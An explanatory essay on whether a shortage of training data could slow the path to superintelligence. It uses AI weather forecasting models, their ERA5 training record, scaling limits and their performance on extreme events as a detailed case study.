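# Is superintelligence bottlenecked by data? Narrow prediction tasks and the broad simulation of human intelligence

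## What the question means and the terms it needs

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people across nearly all cognitive work. AI has already succeeded in some single fields. No human player can beat a good chess program, and AI models now compete with the physics-based forecasts that weather services run. Whether this success can spread to everything else may depend on data, because models learn from examples, and there may be no usable examples for much of what people do. In that case, data would be a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others (chips, money, researchers) helps little.

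Weather forecasting does not have this problem. A weather model predicts quantities that instruments measure, such as temperature, pressure and wind, at fixed places and times. When the measurements come in, forecasters compute the model's error, and they have agreed on standard ways to do so. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI and physics-based forecasting models, takes its baseline from the standard measures used in international exchanges of forecast results, including bias and root mean square error.

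Nobody can do this for "being generally intelligent", because there is no list of inputs, no list of correct outputs, and no rule for scoring outputs. AI that matches people across the full range of abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ widely and there is no standard set of tasks or agreed way to add abilities together. For example, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed on what the model did but argued about whether it counted as a sign of AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

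Some researchers have tried to score general intelligence anyway. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, adapts human psychological tests in ten areas, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten faculties, place each system along the range of human scores, and call the result a starting point. These tests can grade a system after training, but they do not contain the millions of worked examples a system could learn from. Burnell and colleagues want their test items kept private so that no system trains on them. Even a good measure of general intelligence would leave open where the training examples come from.

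### How models learn, and the words for it

Training data are the examples from which a model learns, such as past weather for a weather model or a large part of the public web for a language model. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs the model on an example, compares its output with the right one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

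Text data is measured in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. GovTech Singapore's *Tokens* gives the example "She loves ice-cream", which splits into five tokens: "She", "loves", "ice", "-" and "cream".

The number that training tries to lower is the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the data. A simple example is the root mean square error, which doubles as a standard score for finished forecasts. With N measured values y and predictions ŷ, it is

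RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (y − ŷ)² ]

If a forecast misses by 1 degree in one town and by 7 in another, the average miss is 4 degrees but the RMSE is 5, because squaring makes large misses count for more. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) also notes this property. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

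Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, for instance the next token across billions of web pages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, a model might write fifty versions of a small program, while a verifier (a program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) runs each one against a set of tests. This kind of training more often runs short of tasks whose results can be checked than of text. People who argue about a shortage of "data" generally mean both text and such tasks.

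Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that is many orders of magnitude less than the robotaxi company Waymo needed for its cars.

A learner generalises when it applies what it learned from some cases to new ones. A weather model does this whenever it forecasts next Tuesday, which is not in its training data. Transferring what was learned to a different skill is harder. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), senior research fellow Tom Davidson distinguishes the trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, mastered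 both games. When people disagree about whether AI "generalises", one side is sometimes talking about the network and the other about the algorithm.

### Four tests for a well-specified task

The usual textbook definition of machine learning, by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, supplies most of the terms this question needs. A program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience (as given in Seoul National University's *Machine Learning* lecture notes). For checkers, the task is playing, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is practice games the program plays against itself. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) insist in *What can machine learning do?* that a developer must fully specify all three before applying an algorithm. They name psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases as areas where the right answers are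 hard to obtain.

A task is well specified, then, to the extent that it meets four tests:

1. Fixed inputs. Someone can list in advance what information the system will receive.
2. Fixed outputs. Someone can list in advance what kinds of answer the system may give.
3. An agreed score. People who know the field accept one rule for turning an answer into a number.
4. Measurable answers. Someone can find out what the right answer was, soon enough and cheaply enough to train on it.

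The last two are easy to confuse. A company's owners might all agree to judge its chief executive by profit over ten years, which would give them a score but no measurement until the ten years were over. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how easily developers can train AI on a task depends on how easily they can check the answers. His list of what makes checking easy includes both agreement on what a good solution is and speed, meaning a few seconds per answer.

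| Task | Fixed inputs | Fixed outputs | Agreed score | Measurable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Yes: the state of the atmosphere on a grid | Yes: the same quantities later on | Mostly | Mostly, within days |
| Chess | Yes: the position | Yes: a legal move | Yes: win, draw or loss | Yes for a game, by estimate for a single move |
| Next-token prediction | Yes: the text so far | Yes: a probability for each possible token | Yes: the loss | Yes: the token that came next |
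| Driving | Largely: cameras, route, speed | Yes: a path | In part | In part |
| Running a company | No | No | Disputed | Late, and only once |

Weather gets "mostly" because the score and the answers are both less reliable than they look. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) criticises the habit of judging AI weather models on one or two scores, which favour smooth maps over realistic weather. The answers can also depend on which estimate of past weather is used. Forecasters often check a model against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid, made by fitting a physics model to observations. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre, on record heat and cold in 2020. All three AI models have smaller errors than HRES when checked against a reanalysis called ERA5, but HRES does best when the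 same forecasts are checked against its own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast.

Chess is nearly perfect for training because, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell observe, a computer can simulate the game exactly and so generate millions of correctly labelled examples. But *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) questions whether even chess is well structured. The best move exists in principle, but no machine can compute it in a typical position, so a program maximises an approximate estimate of how good a position is. Over a whole game, the opponent's replies also keep changing the problem. Simon concluded that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that problems mostly acquire their structure when somebody prepares them for a solver. The entries in the table are therefore matters of degree, and a task can move up the table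 if people do the work of structuring it.

Such work is under way in driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 difficult stretches of real driving. The system receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, and it must output a path for the next five seconds. An older score measured the distance between that path and the one the car took. That score fails when several paths are sensible, as when a car could either brake or swerve partly off the road. The Waymo team therefore had experts rate three candidate paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments, and scored systems by how close their paths came to the ones the experts preferred. This gives the task a usable score, though one that depends on the experts' judgement.

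Next-token prediction meets all four tests at least as well as weather forecasting does, even though hardly anyone wants a next-token predictor for its own sake. People want the essay, diagnosis or working program it can produce. Running a company is at the opposite extreme. The relevant inputs can't be listed in advance, the outputs range from setting a price to firing someone, and each firm has only one history, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

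### Three ways to be short of data

"Not enough data" can describe different situations. In the Forethought essay, Davidson sorts them into three kinds and credits the scheme to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that developers need more of the kinds of data they already have, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the performance in the data is not good enough. Developers may have plenty of solutions to hard mathematics problems but want careful step-by-step ones from experts, or they may only need to filter out the bad ones. A shortage of coverage means that the data do not show some skills at all. Davidson's examples are operating machines in a factory and building a financial model in a spreadsheet, where the existing data contain finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone making one.

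The remedy depends on the kind of shortage, since more of the same data fixes a shortage of quantity but does not improve coverage. In practice the kinds overlap, as in driving. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to roughly 0.03%. Another million miles of ordinary road would add a lot of data but very little that is new.

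### The bottleneck argument in four premises

Several writers have argued that missing data will hold back superintelligence. The argument below is a reconstruction, and none of them states it in exactly these words.

1. A skill needs training data for that skill.
2. Precise data exist for few skills.
3. Learning one skill helps little with others.
4. Missing data cannot be made quickly.

Therefore very broad capability arrives slowly.

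The closest published version is *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) by Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI. Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and he does not count reading as practice. He compares training language models on most tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Transformer*, expects models to need vast numbers of expert "trajectories" (step-by-step records of people doing the work) in every field.

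On the second premise, Reed treats programming as the main exception, because the work itself is text. For raising money or negotiating with an armed group, the written record is mostly description and advice. He concedes that his view of what AI companies lack is partly a guess.

The third premise is distinct from the first, since a person could accept one and deny the other. A trained physicist who takes up engineering still needs some engineering practice, but much less than a beginner does. Premise 3 is that models get little of this benefit from what they have already learned. Reed infers this from how uneven models' abilities are and from how developers improve them. By his account, one engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, spends a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. He acknowledges that he may be wrong about how well reinforcement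 learning generalises. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes the same piecemeal work, with researchers gathering and cleaning data for one niche after another. Ng still expects progress to stay rapid, so a person can accept the observation without accepting the conclusion.

Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. First, an AI system confined to a data centre cannot tell whether it is improving at a task if it never sees real success or failure at that task. Second, some data do not exist until customers encounter a product. Nobody knows their preferences before then, so there is nothing to simulate. He argues that greater sample efficiency would not help when no relevant data exist.

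The conclusion depends on all four. If skills carried over well from one task to another, a few precise records might be enough for every task. If people or machines could produce the missing data in a few months, the shortage would delay superintelligence by only those few months. "Slowly" is also relative. Reed doubts that superintelligence would follow soon after AI takes over AI research, but he does not think it impossible.

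The sections on weather models and other narrow tasks test premise 1 by asking how much data of its own a skill needs and whether a model can go beyond the record it was trained on. The comparison of people with models also bears on premise 1. The discussion of skills that have left no usable record addresses premise 2. The section on predicting human text tests premise 3, because language models train on that one narrow task and show many abilities. Premise 4 depends on how much models can learn from a fixed stock of text and how much new data they can make through practice with checked results. The section on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence covers the conclusion, including the 2026 dispute over whether the delay would last months or years.

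## How weather models learn from a precise record

Weather services already run AI forecasts every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made its AI model, AIFS, an official product on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). A second version replaced it on 12 May 2026. It makes a single best forecast and an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts that show how uncertain the outlook is. The ensemble runs four times a day and reaches 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *aifs ens 2.0*). ECMWF announced in May that the single forecast beats its physics-based model on snow cover and on waves several days ahead. Snell (2026) describes experimental AI forecasts that reach six weeks ahead in *AIFS-SUBS*.

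The US weather agency, NOAA, runs a similar set. Its main AI model builds on Google DeepMind's GraphCast, according to NOAA's *NCEP/EMC AIGFS Operational Verification*. Shi (2026) finds it significantly better than NOAA's physics-based model at predicting geopotential height, the altitude at which air pressure drops to a given value, which traces the large-scale flow of air. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the agency's AI ensemble also gives useful forecasts about a day further ahead than its physics-based one. But combining the two ensembles works better than using either alone, which suggests that the physics-based model still gets some things right that the AI model misses. ECMWF also keeps both kinds of model and expects to go on developing them side by side (ECMWF, 2026).

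Weather models learn most of this skill from one dataset, the ERA5 reanalysis of past weather. It is about as good as the training data for any skill, so these models show what can be learned from precise data and how much data is needed.

### How ECMWF made the record

An AI weather model needs the whole state of the atmosphere at each moment, and nobody has measured that. Weather stations are mostly on land, and satellites measure radiation, from which temperature has to be worked out. The ERA5 dataset fills the gaps with a 2016 version of ECMWF's physics-based model. According to ECMWF, the dataset describes the atmosphere for every hour since January 1940, on a grid with points about 31 km apart and 137 levels from the ground up to 80 km.

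To produce ERA5, ECMWF fits the model to past observations with a method called 4D-Var, which works in 12-hour windows. Each window starts with a short forecast that continues from the previous window. 4D-Var calculates what each instrument would have read if this forecast were right and compares that with the real readings. It then searches for the starting state from which the physics model's run through the window best fits both the forecast and the readings, giving more weight to more reliable sources. If the forecast gives 10 degrees at one place, a thermometer there gives 12, and both are equally reliable, the best estimate is 11. The real calculation adjusts millions of quantities together, and the physics model spreads each correction to nearby places and later hours. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues call the result "maps without gaps" in *Global reanalysis*.

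Much of what is on those maps comes from the physics model. Bell (2020) counts 87 billion observations for 1979 to 2018. A typical AI training set takes about 26 trillion numbers from the same forty years of ERA5, or roughly 300 for every observation. According to Hersbach and colleagues, ERA5 took in about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and 24 million a day by the end of 2018, so the ratio fell from about 2,400 numbers for every observation to about 74. The record also contains errors, such as a sudden warming of the upper stratosphere in 2000 that never happened and appears only because ECMWF had changed a setting in the assimilation.

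Making this precise record required a worldwide network of instruments and a physics model good enough to fill in what the instruments missed. Even with both in place, ECMWF began production in early 2016 and did not publish the complete record from 1979 onwards until January 2019. This is some support for the premise that missing data take a long time to make, though three years is not very slow for forty years of global weather.

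AI models may not always need a physics model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from observations alone, without reanalysis, and makes daily forecasts from the latest 30 hours of readings. So far it uses only some of the available instruments. The official AI ensemble still relies on physics for both training and forecasting. According to ECMWF, it is not trained directly on observations, and each forecast starts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

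### From one state to a ten-day forecast

In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept their training procedure simple, which makes it a good example. They describe the atmosphere with 71 variables. Six describe the surface or the whole column of air, such as the temperature two metres above the ground. The other 65 are temperature, humidity, geopotential and two components of wind, each at 13 heights. Every variable has a value at each point on a 721 by 1,440 grid, with points a quarter of a degree apart.

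For example, the model receives the 71 maps for noon on 3 March 1994 and predicts the 71 maps for six that evening. ERA5 also contains the maps for six, so the computer can compare the two sets point by point. The loss is the mean squared error (the RMSE before its square root is taken) over about 74 million values. The team rescales every variable beforehand by its own average and usual spread. Otherwise, errors in surface pressure, which is around 100,000 pascals, would far outweigh errors in humidity, which is a few thousandths of a kilogram per kilogram of air.

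Training then changes the model once for every 16 such examples, based on their average loss. One pass through the training years, 1979 to 2016, changes the model 20,819 times. The team used 2017 to check progress and 2020 for the final test, so the scores come from weather that was not in the training data.

The trained model predicts the weather only six hours ahead. To make a ten-day forecast, the computer feeds each prediction back in as the next input, for 40 steps in total. A model with 204 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, does this in 32 seconds on a single chip.

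Errors build up over a forecast because the model learned from ERA5's states but, from the second step onwards, has to work from its own slightly wrong ones. Developers reduce this problem with a late stage of training in which the model takes several steps in a row and the loss counts the error at each. Subramanian and colleagues used four or eight steps, and GraphCast's developers used up to twelve. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) tracks the errors of similar models over the full ten days. For many variables the error grows fastest on the first day, but for geopotential the growth speeds up towards the middle of the forecast before it slows. A low error at six hours is therefore an imperfect guide to the error on day ten.

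Training on squared error also pushes a model towards the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average will not occur. Suppose that next week's temperature in some town will be either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal chances. A forecast of 15 always has a squared error of 25, while a forecast of 10 has an error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. The model therefore moves towards 15 in training, and on a weather map the same averaging blurs storms and fronts.

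ECMWF's AI ensemble avoids much of this by training on a different score, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, as ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains. For an ensemble of N forecasts x₁ to x_N and an outcome x, a common form is

CRPS = (1/N) · Σ |xᵢ − x| − (1/2N²) · Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first part of the score penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread between the forecasts. Two forecasts of 10 and 20 degrees score 2.5 whether the temperature turns out to be 10 or 20, while a single forecast of 15 scores 5 (lower is better). The training data are the same in both cases, so even with the right answers, developers must choose a score that rewards the kind of forecast they want.

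### How much data this is

The size of the record follows from the grid:

71 × 721 × 1,440 ≈ 74 million numbers in each state

74 million × 350,000 states ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ numbers in all

Subramanian and colleagues give 350,000 as a round number for the hourly states from 1979 to 2022. This is a bit low, since those 44 years contain about 386,000 hours. The 38 years they train on contain about 333,000.

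Most of the 26 trillion numbers in the record nearly repeat others. The map for one o'clock is almost the same as the map for noon. A large storm covers hundreds of grid points and lasts for days, so neighbouring points and hours mostly describe the same storm. ECMWF's method for making ERA5 adds to the overlap, because all the hourly states in a 12-hour window come from one fitted run of the physics model. There are about 32,000 such windows in 44 years.

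The number of separate examples in the record therefore depends on what the model has to learn. The record contains a great many examples of how air moves over six hours, but only 44 winters for learning anything that depends on the season, and even fewer strong El Niño events, such as those of 1997–98 and 2015–16. The shortage of examples is even worse for rare extremes.

The weather record also grows by only one year each year. Adding ERA5's earlier decades, from 1940 to 1978, would nearly double its length, but they are based on far fewer observations, especially before weather satellites. ECMWF has begun work on a successor, ERA6, and expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). A better reconstruction of the same years would improve the quality of the data but add little to their quantity.

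### Why the record is enough

Just over forty years of overlapping maps are enough for very good forecasts, probably mainly because the physics never changes. Air over Chile in 1983 followed the same laws as air over Norway in 2026, so a model can learn the same rules from every place and hour in the record. The network that Subramanian and colleagues used applies the same adjustable numbers to every patch of the map, so what it learns about a front over the Pacific also applies over the Atlantic. It also receives the coordinates, so it can still learn that mountains and coasts matter. A company's history is much less helpful in this respect, because a price that worked in one market may fail in the next.

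The task is also close to having a single right answer. Most of the weather over the next six hours is existing weather that moves and develops, and the input contains nearly everything that determines how it will do so. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five well-known models under the same conditions and found that two did well even with a single main processing layer. They concluded that change over six hours is close to linear, meaning the output shifts roughly in proportion to the input. This conclusion calls for some caution because Subramanian's group found a slight advantage for networks with more layers when they trained with more computation. Either way, the rule for six hours is far simpler than the rule for ten days. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow, and no quantity of training data will give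 an exact forecast for a particular afternoon next month.

A weather model also gets far more feedback from a single example, which yields 74 million corrections, than a chess player gets from a game. Each correction gives the size and direction of an error at a known place. Many of the corrections overlap, as the maps do, but almost all of the model's output is checked. A game of chess yields one result after dozens of moves, and the player has to work out which moves deserve the credit.

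### What more data buys

Researchers measure the value of data with a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or computation. Yu and colleagues fitted one for data:

L(D) = α · D^(−β)

Here D is the amount of data the model has processed, α sets the starting level, and β sets how fast the loss falls. With a larger β, each extra batch of data helps more. The last two columns below are calculated from β.

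| Model | β | Tenfold data divides the loss by | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 0.51 | 3.2 | 3.9 times as much |
| AIFS (ECMWF) | 0.46 | 2.9 | 4.5 times as much |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 0.43 | 2.7 | 5.0 times as much |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | 0.36 | 2.3 | 6.9 times as much |
| SFNO (NVIDIA) | 0.34 | 2.2 | 7.7 times as much |

The models share the same training data, so the differences come from how each one is built and trained. A developer can therefore get more from a fixed record by changing the model, and the gap between Aurora and SFNO is fairly large. But the loss is a squared error, so when Aurora's loss falls by a factor of 3.2, its typical error in degrees or metres per second falls by a factor of only about 1.8.

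D counts every example the model processes, including repeats, so the table does not show what ten times as much recorded weather would do. Yu's team used states at six-hour intervals from 1979 to 2020, about 61,000 in total. At four bytes a number, these take up roughly 18 terabytes, yet the team compares models at 100 terabytes. Much of that total must be repeated states, whether as input, as target or in another pass. β therefore describes how quickly a model improves as training continues. Measuring the value of new weather data would require an experiment that varies the number of distinct years.

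One result in the study suggests that too little data may limit the gains from other inputs. Making Pangu-Weather larger helped little with 15 terabytes of processed data but helped more with 30.

Subramanian and colleagues ran into this limit much more directly. They trained 15 models, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, with different amounts of computation, and found the best combination of model size and training length for each amount. Within that range, the loss fell smoothly as computation increased. In their fit, the best model for ten times as much computation is about 3.8 times as large and trains on about 2.7 times as many examples. The record soon runs out of new examples, so the larger runs have to train on the same weather more than once.

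They then trained two models to test whether the trend would continue. One had 385 million parameters and went through the training years about 6 times. The other had 1.24 billion parameters and went through them about 14 times, using 37.5 times as much computation as the largest runs in the fit. If the trend had held, the extra computation would have cut the loss by more than half. Both models' losses levelled off above the projected values.

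The way they levelled off suggests that the data was limiting them. Their loss on the training years kept falling almost to the projected value, while their loss on the separate checking year stopped at around 0.005. Such a gap usually means a model is fitting details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The team tried stronger regularisation, a standard remedy that makes such details harder to fit. This narrowed the gap, but the loss on the checking year was slightly worse, near 0.006.

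The team considers limited data the most likely cause. That seems right, though they tried only one kind of network at one grid spacing and lacked the resources to test other learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for the largest model. Better settings might have recovered part of the shortfall. Finer grids, or data from other parts of the Earth system such as the oceans, might also move the limit. Kiefer and colleagues add that the trends hold best for the error averaged over all variables, and that many individual variables depart from them late in the forecast.

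The team measured a data bottleneck. Its largest run took 64 chips for 3.3 days, which is tiny by the standards of language models. More chips would have been easy to find, but the weather record from 1979 to 2016 is fixed. The limit appeared late, after the team's 204-million-parameter model had already outperformed ECMWF's main physics-based forecast and matched GraphCast with about six hours of training on 32 chips.

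## What weather models can predict that the record does not contain

A model trained on the weather of 1979 to 2016 has no example of weather more extreme than the record for those years. Checking whether it can still forecast such weather helps test premise 1, that a skill needs training data for that skill. The test is unusually clean because researchers know exactly what is in the record and can delete parts of it. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

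### Deleting the strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, without strong tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons). The air pressure at a storm's centre falls as the storm strengthens, so they deleted every state in which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, roughly Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the record.

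A smaller record alone might make a model worse, so the team also trained a control on a record that was just as short but kept all the strong storms. Two other versions were trained on records that lacked strong storms in only one ocean. The team trained each version from five random starting points, for a total of 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
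|---|---|
| Full record, 1979–2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter deleted, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms deleted everywhere | Storms stop growing at about Category 3 |
| Strong storms deleted in the western Pacific only | Storms there intensify, but usually less than with the full record |
| Strong storms deleted in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensify, but less than with the full record |

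The model trained without strong storms failed badly on Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the model trained on the full record, and from the control model, took Lee's pressure below 970 hectopascals, the team's threshold for Category 5. When the strong storms were left out of training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

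The usual scores did not reveal the problem. All these versions had about the same average error over the globe and predicted the storms' paths about equally well. A storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

The reduced record still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, from winter storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the storms' different mechanisms. Tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour, while winter storms run on the contrast between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, because they work the same way.

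Because the versions differ only in their training data, the experiment shows that the missing examples caused FourCastNet's failure. But it covers only one model and one kind of weather. The team expects newer models to fail similarly because they learn in the same way, which is plausible but untested. Training a single version took a week on four chips, and newer models need far more computing.

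### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai almost twice as much rain as any storm in the local training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide, compared with an earlier maximum of 33 mm. They estimate that rain this heavy falls there about once in 150 years. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

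The models could have extrapolated this from weaker rain around Dubai, or they could have learned it from similar storms in other places, some of which brought even more rain. The team calls the second possibility translocation.

To find out which, the team trained GraphCast a little further on altered data. They left Dubai's own history unchanged but capped the rain at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms everywhere else. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. Its global accuracy barely changed over 72 test dates.

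This is good evidence that GraphCast applies to Dubai what it learns elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data contained false examples, in which a storm with enough moisture for 60 mm of rain produced only 30 mm. Even a model that had learned the correct link between moisture and rain would unlearn it from such examples. The cyclone experiment is more convincing about extrapolation because it deleted storms instead of falsifying them.

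Models also underestimate extremes that are within the range of their training data, so a forecast that is too weak doesn't prove that the data lacked similar examples. Sun and colleagues studied five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each peaked at roughly 90 to 100 mm of rain. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. They attribute part of the underestimate to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail.

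An event's rarity also doesn't reliably indicate whether an AI model will predict it poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model on 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's average position error was 13.5% smaller than the ECMWF model's on ordinary paths and 9.4% larger on the 14 typhoons that turned suddenly. But on the seven that looped, which were rarer still, its error was 32.9% smaller, though seven storms are too few to support a strong conclusion.

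Premise 1 therefore holds for weather in a weaker form. FourCastNet needed strong examples of the same kind of storm, but they could come from another ocean. Whether two storms are the same kind depends on how they work, and matching a single number such as pressure was not enough.

### The 2026 dispute over record weather

Experiments on single storms don't show how well AI models predict record weather in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever temperature or wind at a grid point on land went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. By this count, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records came from far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring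 points.

The team compared five AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, an operational version of each, and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. Over all days, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and the team found the same pattern in 2018. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. Their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the models had a soft cap near the old local extreme. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models cannot extrapolate properly, whereas physical equations still hold in unprecedented weather.

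Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. Training on squared error pushes a model towards the average of the possible outcomes, which mutes extremes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a city will reach 36 degrees and a 10% chance that it will reach a record 41. The best forecast under squared error is 36.5, well short of the record, even if the model has learned the odds exactly. HRES is a single run of a physics model, so it can forecast 41.

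Their remedy is to compare ensembles, which give a range of outcomes. They tested two of Google's probabilistic AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 9 to 17% of heat records were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast, compared with 39 to 45% for the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 had 64 forecasts in each ensemble and the physics model had 50, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap.

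A simple correction does close this gap, however. The physics ensemble's forecasts lie too close together, and after the team adjusted them statistically, using errors from earlier years, only 9 to 16% of records lay above all of them. WeatherNext 2 still came out ahead on the Brier score, which grades the forecast probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics ensemble by 24%, while the statistical correction improved on it by 14%. This smaller lead is better evidence for the AI model than the large difference in missed records.

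The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. That estimate contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The two AI models no longer had a consistent lead when checked against ERA5, so the team turned to 5,778 weather stations. There, 50 to 52% of records lay above every forecast in an AI ensemble, and 62 to 63% lay above every forecast in a physics ensemble. The AI models also did better against the station data, but by a smaller margin than in the main comparison.

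Zhang's team found that the AI models forecast too few records and that HRES had smaller errors when records fell. Averaging explains only the first finding. In the earlier example of a town with equal chances of 10 and 20 degrees, a forecast of 15 has a smaller squared error on average than a random pick from the two, even on the days that reach 20.

So HRES must have had some other advantage on those days. Its bias over the whole year was small, so a general tendency to forecast too warm doesn't explain the result. It may have had better information about the coming extremes. It also runs on a finer grid, and Zhang's team checked it against its own starting states, which may share its local errors. Wessel and colleagues note that ECMWF's physics-based model scores worse when ERA5 is the reference.

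Both teams may be right about the forecasts they tested. Single forecasts from these AI models understate records, but good AI ensembles can still give better odds of record heat than the physics ensemble. Neither study isolates extrapolation, though, because both define a record relative to each location's own history. London broke its record in July 2022 with temperatures that are ordinary in hotter countries, so a model could have learned about such heat from other places. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have the same trouble beyond their training range, since those models learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year and do not rule this out. Sun's team deleted extremes from FourCastNet's training data and retrained it. Doing the same with a probabilistic model would be a more direct test.

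### The score is part of the task

How well a model forecasts tropical cyclones depends on what developers ask it to predict. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN gave better probability forecasts of the storm's position than ECMWF's physics ensemble. But the strongest winds it predicted were too weak, while the physics ensemble's were within 10% of the reference on average. FGN did capture the relationship between wind and pressure in a storm, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference.

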